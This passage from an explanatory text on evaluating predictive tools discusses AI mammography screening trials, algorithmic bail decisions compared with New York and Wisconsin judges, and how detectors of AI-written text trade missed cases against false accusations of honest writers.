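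At first screenings, the AI found slightly more cancers and recalled 47 fewer women per 1,000. The difference in cancers could be due to chance (its interval runs from −0.03 to 1.64 per 1,000), but the difference in recalls could not. At later screenings, the AI found 2 more cancers and raised about 17 more false alarms per 1,000 women, or about 9 false alarms for each extra cancer.

Previous mammograms probably explain much of this. Human readers can check whether a suspicious area was already there three years earlier, but Google's AI doesn't use earlier images. Readers lose that advantage at a first screening because there are no earlier images to compare.

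About 86% of the women were attending a later screening, so their results largely determine the totals. O'Hare wrote in a news story for Imperial College London that the AI "had fewer false positives" than humans. That was true of the first screenings, but the AI had more across all the women.

### Resetting the threshold on new mammograms

Kelly and colleagues had chosen a separate threshold for each service, using earlier mammograms from other women. They aimed to find as many cancers as possible without recalling more women than the service could handle. They then tried the AI on current patients at two of the services, which run 12 screening sites in London. Between November 2023 and February 2024, it read mammograms from 9,266 women without affecting their care.

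After about two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than planned. The researchers had wanted its recall rate to be no more than 2 points above the first readers'. They also wanted it to send fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration as two human readers would. They chose a stricter threshold using the new mammograms and continued:

| | AI's recall rate | First readers' recall rate | Gap in points |
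|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of these women, so nearly all of the extra recalls were false alarms, and the gap in recall rates is close to the loss of specificity. By this estimate, the AI's loss of specificity at its initial thresholds exceeded the study's 5-point margin at both services. At the second service, the loss was still about 5 points after the reset, well above the 2-point target.

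The AI had not become worse at recognising cancer. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the researchers used the same short follow-up for each. It still ranked the images well, but healthy women's scores were now more likely to be above the threshold, which the AUC doesn't measure.

The initial thresholds were based on data from 2016. Since then, some services had switched to a newer mammography machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Even in the 2016 data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, especially at the second service, which changed the AI's target.

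The researchers had to reset the threshold without knowing how this would affect sensitivity, because follow-up results weren't available after two weeks. They used the recall rate instead. A stricter threshold catches the same number of cancers or fewer, but the live phase included only 73 cancers and followed the women for three months, so it can't show whether the AI kept its 10-point lead.

The AI's headline result of 54.1% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity applies to a particular set of thresholds, machines and years. After a reset, its specificity depends partly on the researchers, who pick the threshold to produce a certain recall rate. A claim about the AI in use would also have to cover the resetting procedure, including how often a service checks the threshold, what it aims for, and how the AI then performs on mammograms not used in the adjustment. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge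 that a threshold may not work everywhere and recommend continuous monitoring.

Other systems have the same problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a different commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of machine. With the same threshold of 23 out of 100 for all three, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms and caught 90.5% of the cancers in them, but it flagged only 5.0% of the Philips mammograms and caught 65.7% of the cancers.

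Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the share of mammograms the AI flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers it caught from 109 to 111 out of 130. On the Philips machines, though, the AI caught only 27 of the 35 cancers, compared with 33 for the usual pair of radiologists. These results are probably too favorable to the AI, since the researchers chose the thresholds using the test mammograms.

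### Replacing the second reader

The comparison with first readers doesn't show what would happen if a service used the AI, because in Britain a single reader's decision isn't final. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise the number of cancers detected by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on a service's arbitration rules, but their calculation stopped before arbitration itself.

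Warren and colleagues had people do the arbitration, using mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, 723 of whom had cancer. In one version, the original first and second readers' opinions determined which cases went to arbitration. In the other, the AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. They knew when one of the opinions came from the AI, as they would in a clinic.

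| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either reader could trigger a recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity if either reader could trigger a recall | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the process with the AI flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the process without it. After arbitration, the difference was about 9. The number of cancers detected rose by about 2.5% instead of the predicted 18% to 20%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

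The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only between screenings or at the next visit. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. Overruling the AI was usually right, since the arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 disputed recalls of healthy women. About three-quarters of the 93 had earlier mammograms, so the arbitrators may have seen that a suspicious area hadn't changed. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI.

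The AI's advantage in sensitivity therefore mostly disappeared once people had to act on its advice. But the non-inferiority claim is better supported here than in the comparison with first readers. The interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, and the interval for specificity runs from no difference to 0.6 points better, so the new process would still be non-inferior with margins of 1 point. At the lower end of the sensitivity interval, it would miss about one more cancer for every 9,000 women.

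The main gain was in readers' time. The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. But the study used old mammograms and thresholds suited to them, and at the recall rates seen at the start of the live phase, the arbitrators would have had much more work.

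### The Swedish trial of a whole workflow

MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, tested AI in actual screening. It compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a process built around Transpara, the system that did worse than first readers in Denmark. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist reads a mammogram if the AI scores it from 1 to 9, and two read it if the score is 10, as it is for about 10% of women. The radiologists see the scores and the AI's marks on the images. By default, they recall the 1% of women with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms.

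Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity was the same with and without the AI, even though nobody adjusted a threshold afterwards to make the two match. Sensitivity was significantly higher with the AI, so on these measures the process with the AI was better however one weighs missed cancers against false positives. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed that the AI also reduced the number of readings by 44.2%.

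The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening is supposed to prevent. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, or up to about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. According to the registry entry, they were weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings, and the AI saved about 880 of them. Under this margin, at most one extra interval cancer is therefore acceptable for about every 2,500 readings saved. At 25 seconds per reading, the average Kelly and colleagues use, that is about 17 hours of work.

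The interval cancer rate with the AI was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial only just passed. It supports the claim that the AI process isn't much worse at preventing interval cancers, but doesn't show that it's better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

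Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than the 5.0 found by the two radiologists, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at a later screening anyway, and others might never have harmed the woman. They all raise the measured sensitivity, but only longer follow-up can show how much finding them helped. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial didn't assess long-term outcomes and tested one AI on one type of machine in one country.

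A software update could also change which women's mammograms go to two radiologists under a rule that sends them every score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of an AI that use the same 10-point scale. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%.

MASAI doesn't show how well Transpara reads mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and decided whom to recall. The benefit could have come from the AI's marks, from directing the second reading to the highest-risk women, or from radiologists paying more attention when they saw a high score. The trial's success therefore doesn't contradict Transpara's poor results when it was used alone in Denmark.

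ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested AI reading mammograms alone. According to the same meta-analysis, the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. This ratio does not account for false alarms.

In November 2026, England launched the EDITH trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026), so EDITH will also test radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone.

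## Bail decisions in New York: an algorithm against lenient and strict judges

Breast screening programmes eventually learn which women had cancer, including most of those they didn't recall, but when a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. This means nobody can count the judge's false alarms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) got around part of this problem by using the fact that some New York judges release many more people than others.

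### What the court records contain

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. At the time of the study, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues started with 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013, set some aside for a final check, and worked with the other 554,689. Defendants counted as jailed if they stayed in jail for any reason, including being unable to pay bail.

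The judges released 73.6% of defendants. About 15% of those released missed a court date and 26% were arrested again. The paper calls its main outcome "crime", but in the New York results the term means missing a court date.

The algorithm used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learned from the defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not from their race or sex. Its AUC was a modest 0.71, measured only on defendants whom judges had released.

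Jailing a defendant is equivalent to flagging a case. A missed case is a released defendant who doesn't return to court, and a false alarm is a jailed defendant who would have returned. As in the veterans' hospitals, the records include the missed cases but not the false alarms.

A simple comparison could therefore mislead. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. His file looks harmless, but the judge may have seen him threaten to flee. Most released defendants with similar files came back to court, but they may not have made such threats, so their record may not show whether he would have returned.

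### Jailing more of the lenient judges' defendants

The solution, called contraction, depends on how New York assigns judges. Defendants get whichever judge is working that shift, so within one courthouse, period and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar people. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, and 100 of them miss court. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, and 80 of them miss court.
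2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk.
3. The researchers pretend to jail the 100 riskiest, which brings the number released down to 800. The records show that 35 of those 100 missed court.
4. That leaves 65 missed court dates among 800 released defendants, compared with the strict judge's 80.

Every outcome in this comparison is known, because everyone the algorithm "jails" was actually released. The algorithm can also stop jailing people once missed court dates fall to 80, which shows how many fewer people it needs to jail than the strict judge.

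Each judge can be plotted as a point using two numbers, the share of defendants the judge jailed and the share of all the judge's defendants who were released and missed court. Contraction traces a curve that starts at the lenient judges' point.

This plot replaces the ROC plot, but it can still show Pareto dominance. If two judges see similar defendants and jail the same number, the judge with fewer missed court dates must have jailed more of the people who would have missed court and fewer of those who would have returned. The same reasoning applies to an algorithm, and it doesn't require knowing how many of the defendants would have missed court.

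Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency and compared the four stricter groups with the most lenient one. The last two columns show what the algorithm achieved by jailing more of the lenient group's defendants:

| Judges | Extra defendants jailed, in points | Judges' reduction in missed court dates | Algorithm's reduction with the same extra jailing | Extra jailing the algorithm needed to match the judges' reduction |
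|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

Taking the four groups together, the algorithm needed about 48% as much extra jailing to get the judges' results.

The table also suggests that the stricter judges chose their extra detainees poorly. If the five groups had similar caseloads, the most lenient group released about 84% of its defendants. Jailing 6.6 percentage points more at random would then have cut missed court dates by about 8%, and the second most lenient group cut them by 9.9%. The strictest group cut them by 30.7%, while random choice would have cut them by about 27%.

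Averaging made the dermatologists look worse than they were, but it doesn't explain this result, because the judges' five points lie close to a straight line and their average is almost on that line.

One weakness is that the algorithm chose only among defendants the lenient judges had already released. If those judges were unusually good at noticing signs of danger that aren't in the file, some of the algorithm's lead is due to them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at this. Chan and colleagues found large differences in skill among radiologists, so the assumption may not hold for judges. Even if it fails, the results show that lenient judges followed by the algorithm would have done better than strict judges alone.

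### The 24.7% and 41.9% figures

The best-known results come from a different calculation, in which the algorithm makes every decision. It would release some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how often those people would have missed court. They assumed the rate would be the same as for released defendants with the same predicted risk.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Released and missed court |
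|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, jailing as many people | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, with as many missed court dates | 153 | 113 |

The second row shows the 24.7% reduction in "crime" and the third shows the 41.9% reduction in jailing. A similar calculation for felony defendants in 40 large US urban counties gave reductions of 18.8% in "crime" and 24.5% in jailing.

These figures are weaker evidence than contraction because they depend on the accuracy of the estimated outcomes. If judges jail people partly because of real warning signs that the files leave out, those people are riskier than they appear from their files, and the true gains are smaller. The paper's abstract puts "up to" before both percentages, and news reports that omit those words present a simulated best case as a finding.

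Some direct evidence suggests that judges misjudge risk. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. These outcomes were observed rather than estimated, but they don't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

### Two ends of a frontier

The second and third rows of the table are the two ends of a range of settings for the algorithm. Every setting between them would mean less jailing and fewer missed court dates than under the judges, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't name one as the best.

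Choosing a setting means deciding how much jailing is worth one more kept court date. Moving from the third row to the second means jailing 111 more people to prevent 28 missed court dates, or about 4 people for each missed date prevented. Pretrial detention lasts two to three months on average, so preventing one missed date takes roughly 8 to 12 months of jail time, split among 4 people. The tradeoff is better at first, when the algorithm is jailing the riskiest of those 111 people, and gets worse as it reaches safer ones. Someone who thinks both harms matter would therefore probably choose a setting in the middle.

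The algorithm can't decide how lenient bail decisions should be, and its developers have no special authority to do so. Each judge now decides separately, which is partly why some New Yorkers are jailed when the judge on the next shift would have released them. If a court used the algorithm, whoever set its threshold would decide for everyone. New York's legislature made part of the decision in 2019, when it abolished cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so the judges' results from 2008 to 2013 are no longer a good description of how the city's courts work.

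Matching by release rate has a practical advantage over the matched comparisons in breast screening. A court knows its release rate immediately, so it can set the threshold to a planned rate without waiting for outcomes.

### What the algorithm wasn't scored on

A judge may release a high-risk defendant on purpose. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), a research group that has studied the same question in New York, cites, for example, leniency towards younger defendants or those with unusual family circumstances. A judge who releases a single mother with a poor court attendance record may know the risk exactly and think her children matter more. If she then misses court, the comparison counts that against the judge and gives no credit for any benefit to her children.

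A judge might ignore missed court dates and worry mainly about violence, in which case an algorithm trained on court attendance could do badly on what the judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection for goals they could measure. When the algorithm released the same share of defendants as the judges did, it reduced every kind of new arrest they checked, including arrests for violent crime. This is partly because the same people tend to be high-risk on every measure.

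They also tested whether the algorithm's gains came from jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up 82.0% of all defendants:

| | Reduction in missed court dates | Black or Hispanic share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 88.9% |
| Algorithm with no racial constraint | 24.7% | 90.1% |
| Algorithm with the judges' racial shares | 24.6% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm with equal release rates for all groups | 23.0% | 82.0% |

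Without a constraint, the algorithm slightly increased the racial disparity, although it had no information about race. Making release rates equal across racial groups removed the disparity and reduced the gain by less than two percentage points. Per 1,000 defendants, this meant jailing about 18 fewer Black or Hispanic people and 18 more people from other groups. But it requires a different risk threshold for each group, which US courts might not allow.

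Equal release rates are only one idea of fairness. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compared white and Black defendants in New York who had the same risk of misconduct. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions and the rest to differences in risk. Someone who considers only the two-thirds unfair would not want to equalise the rates completely.

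Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the case files, and following it led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. They conclude that whatever judges respond to outside the file, such as a defendant's manner in court, is mostly noise. But the judges' decisions would also look worse than the model's if judges sometimes departed from their usual practice because a defendant had a sick parent. The tests therefore rule out violence and race as explanations for the judges' worse results, but provide little evidence about concern for family circumstances or other unrecorded goals.

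### Testing for mistakes when preferences are unknown

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any reasonable preferences could explain a judge's decisions. Chan and colleagues separated radiologists' skill from their caution by assuming a particular model of how radiologists decide. Rambachan's test needs fewer assumptions but is sometimes inconclusive.

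A judge is assumed to apply the same standard to everyone in a group of defendants, such as people of the same race and similar age. The judge should release those whose risk is below some threshold and jail those above it. The judge can choose any threshold and use private information about each person. But if the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate, released defendants of one type cannot have a higher failure rate than jailed defendants of another type would have had if released.

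Random assignment gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants, so the lenient judges' results can be used to calculate an upper bound on the risk of the people strict judges jail. Suppose lenient judges release 95% of defendants with clean records, and 10% of those released miss court. Even if everyone they jailed would have missed court, only 14.5% of all defendants with clean records would miss court if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 75% of such defendants, and 6% of those released miss court, which is 4.5% of the total. The people the strict judge jailed would then account for at most the other 10% of the total. Since they make up 25% of defendants, at most 40% of them would have missed court.

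Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed several earlier court dates, and 55% of them miss court again. Releasing them implies a threshold of at least 55%, but jailing people whose risk is 40% or less implies a threshold of at most 40%. No single threshold fits both, so the judge must be misjudging somebody's risk.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The other judges may also make mistakes that are too small or too scattered for the test to detect.

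The result depends on which characteristics can affect a judge's preferences. If judges are deliberately gentler with people who have missed court before, perhaps because many of them are homeless, the strict judge in the example isn't making a mistake about risk. The test can't rule this out, but researchers who use it have to state which preferences it excludes.

In Rambachan's simulations, replacing judges with an algorithm in the decisions where the mistakes occur gave better results than leaving the judges in charge. That is a narrower proposal than having an algorithm decide every case. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreported the estimate as a claim that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges. The 20% is the estimated share of judges who make systematic mistakes, and such a judge could be wrong about many defendants or only a few. The article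 does report Rambachan's caution that replacing judges wouldn't necessarily be better, because that depends on the goals of the justice system.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The New York judges in these studies could not see the algorithm they were compared with. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a US city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

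For each judge, the economists compared the misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of people. Being cautious therefore doesn't help or hurt a judge in this comparison. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the economists used the near-random assignment of cases to deal with missing outcomes.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events. The figures are the same in the version published by the Review of Economic Studies.

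The 90% figure is better evidence about prediction than a comparison with the average judge, because it also shows that some judges know something useful. If a court stopped judges from overruling the algorithm, it would lose their good overrides too. The court might do better to let only the successful judges overrule the algorithm, although a judge's record would have to be long enough to separate skill from luck. The comparison measures only misconduct, so an override that kept a family together would count as a mistake if the defendant then missed court.

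Judges' caution can also change with their circumstances. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges feel safer releasing someone when they can share the blame with an algorithm.

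A judge's point on the plot therefore partly reflects political pressure. If researchers had measured the judges in the month before an election, they might have matched the algorithm to a lower release rate than the same judges would have chosen a few weeks later.

### A randomised test in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random subset of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that adds up points for nine factors such as age and earlier missed court dates. Seeing the score had little effect on the judge's decisions overall.

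*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trial to compare the judge's decisions without the score, the judge's decisions with it, and decisions based on the score alone. It examines whether the judge imposed cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble if released without it, and whether the judge released people who did cause trouble.

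Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes here. The two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would have caused no trouble if released. If the judge correctly releases 10 more of these people per 1,000 cases after seeing the score, the judge must impose unnecessary bail on 10 fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in unnecessary bail decisions without knowing the number in either group.

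This doesn't work for the score alone, because the score sometimes recommends release for people for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. In those cases the researchers could calculate only the best and worst possible results.

The score didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model from 2024 reduced accuracy. An earlier version of the paper also reports that the score recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

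The Wisconsin and New York studies tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Wisconsin score is a simple checklist, while Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases. The Wisconsin team also tested the score's recommendations as the court received them, with the thresholds already set. In New York, the researchers adjusted the algorithm's threshold until it released as many people as the judges did. Part of the Wisconsin score's poor result may therefore come from its preset thresholds.

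## Detecting AI-written text: software against experienced readers

Researchers who test detectors of AI-written text can avoid the bail studies' problem of missing outcomes. They know who wrote each text if they have a model write half of them and take the rest from newspapers and magazines. Missing one AI-written essay usually does limited harm, but a false alarm accuses an honest writer of cheating. This is roughly the reverse of cancer screening, where a miss is usually the worse error. In 2026 the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected 18% of the submissions to its position paper track without review because a detector called Pangram had labelled them fully AI-written, according to Jessica's blog post *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026).

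### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to judge whether 300 English articles were AI-written. Each of the five sets had 30 articles from American publications and 30 that a model wrote from the same titles and subtitles. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second, GPT-4o with paraphrasing in the third and o1-pro in the fourth. For the fifth set, o1-pro was instructed to avoid every telltale sign that the readers had listed, a technique known as humanizing.

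Five freelancers tried the first set of articles. Four rarely used language models or never used them for writing, and they flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then tested ten more freelancers with similar experience, and kept the four who passed a short trial and got at least 90% of the first set right. The first set therefore helped select the readers, but leaving it out changes their average rates by less than 2 percentage points.

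The five experienced readers answered yes or no, while the software needed thresholds:

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | Own judgment |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | Own judgment |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | Own judgment |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | Own judgment |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | Own judgment |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | Three votes |
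| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | Vendor's label |
| Pangram, version for humanized text | 99.3% | 2.7% | Vendor's label |
| GPTZero | 84.0% | 0.7% | Vendor's label |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.7% | 2.0% | 5% false positives on 40 other articles |
| Binoculars, accuracy setting | 66.7% | 1.3% | Developers' recommendation |
| Binoculars, cautious setting | 40.0% | 0% | Developers' recommendation |
| RADAR | 15.3% | 2.0% | 5% false positives on 40 other articles |

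(The GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT rows are averages of the five sets, because the paper's overall figures for them don't match its results for each set.)

Pangram dominates four of the five readers. Reader 5 wrongly flagged two human articles to Pangram's three, but missed ten AI articles to Pangram's three. On these counts, Reader 5 is the better choice for anyone who thinks one false accusation is worse than seven missed AI articles. But that conclusion depends on a difference of one human article, which chance could easily reverse. The thresholds for Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR are even less reliable. A 5% rate on 40 articles is two articles, and the true rate at that threshold could be from about 1% to 17%.

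The readers' error rates also changed with the AI model. Reader 3 caught every article by Claude, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones, because this reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. Reader 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last set, up from at most 7% in any earlier set.

### What a majority vote does to an operating point

The majority vote made one mistake in 300 articles, although every individual reader made at least 11. To see how voting does this, suppose that five readers each flag 90% of AI texts and 10% of human texts, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The panel's results depend on how many votes it takes to flag a text:

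| Votes needed | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Five people who answer only yes or no can produce an ROC curve together, because the number of votes required to call a text AI-written works as a threshold. With three votes required, the panel makes fewer errors of both kinds than any one of its members. Of 10,000 human authors, a single reader would accuse 1,000 of using AI, and the panel would accuse 86. In the equal-variance model, d′ rises from 2.6 for a single reader to 4.8 for the panel.

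Russell's five readers have an average sensitivity of 86.9% and an average false positive rate of 5.6%, both worse than Pangram's, but their majority vote is better than Pangram on both measures. As with the dermatologists, the average describes one reader picked at random, while the majority vote describes all five reading every article. A claim that software beats "experienced readers" can therefore be true or false depending on which is meant.

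Voting helps only to the extent that readers make different mistakes. If all five readers in the example were wrong about the same texts, the panel would be no better than one of them. The errors of Russell's readers were close to independent. If each had erred independently, at the rates they showed in each set, the majority would have missed about 1.2 AI articles and wrongly flagged about 0.1 human ones, and it actually missed 1 and flagged 0. This may be because the readers looked at different things. In their written explanations, one mentioned the names that AI models tend to invent, another whether quotations sounded natural, and another how the article flowed. But there were too few errors to rule out some overlap.

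Voting also does little to help people who can barely tell the texts apart. A majority vote of five independent readers as inaccurate as the inexperienced freelancers would flag 62% of AI texts and 54% of human texts.

A panel of five readers is an unusual standard of comparison for a school, where a student's essay normally goes to one teacher, who may have no experience with AI text. The panel cost about $14 per article, at about $2.80 per reading, and had a week to read each set of 60. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, so they would have accused 36% of the human authors. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at an American university to rate how likely it was that AI had written each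 essay. The officers' AUC was 0.70, but GPTZero supplied the labels treated as correct, so this result can't show whether the officers or the software judged better.

The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%, or 200 false accusations for every 10,000 such articles.

### A cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then adjust each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on texts known to be human. For a cap of 1%, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of human-written abstracts. The same threshold would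 not work for every detector, because their scales differ. In *Who Writes What* (2025), a threshold of 0.5 led one detector, Binoculars, to flag no human texts and another, GLTR, to flag 99.3% of them.

The cap on false accusations turns a value judgment into a rule that anyone can check. A university with a cap of 0.5% has decided to accuse no more than 50 of every 10,000 honest writers, however many AI-written essays it misses as a result. Under net benefit, catching more AI-written essays can make up for more false accusations at a stated rate.

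A cap on false alarms also implies an exchange rate between missed AI texts and false accusations, but the rate depends on how common AI writing is. Raising the cap from 0.5% to 1% lets the detector OriginalityAI catch 9.4 more of every 100 texts by Claude Opus 4, with 0.5 more false alarms per 100 human texts. If half of all essays are AI-written, a university that keeps the stricter cap misses about 19 more AI-written essays for each false accusation it avoids. If 5% are AI-written, it misses only about one more, so the same cap can reflect quite different values at two universities.

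### How the ranking changes as the cap tightens

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. Here is the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed at each cap:

| Cap | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa (open source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
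| 10% | 0.05% | 2.9% | 0% | 92.8% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 100% | 23.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 100% | 51.3% | 100% |

OriginalityAI is better than GPTZero at a false positive rate of 5%, worse at 1%, and better again at 0.5%. GPTZero fails at 0.5% because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, and about 14 human passages scored near 1. Every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 gave the same false positive rate of 0.71%, and the only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing. Despite this, GPTZero's AUC was above 0.96 on every kind of text.

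Pangram's lead is clear down to a false-alarm cap of 0.5%, but the strictest row is weaker evidence. The test had only 1,992 human passages, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap of 0.01%, and Pangram raised one. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. Showing that a detector's rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts with no false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) comes closer, with Pangram 4 flagging two of 20,100 web pages from a control period when AI text should have been almost absent. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.04%.

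### How many accusations are false

The number of innocent students that a detector accuses depends on the cap, while the share of accusations that are false also depends on how many essays are AI-written. This table assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI essays and uses up its whole cap:

| Cap | Innocent students accused if all 10,000 essays are human | False share of accusations, 1% AI-written | 10% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
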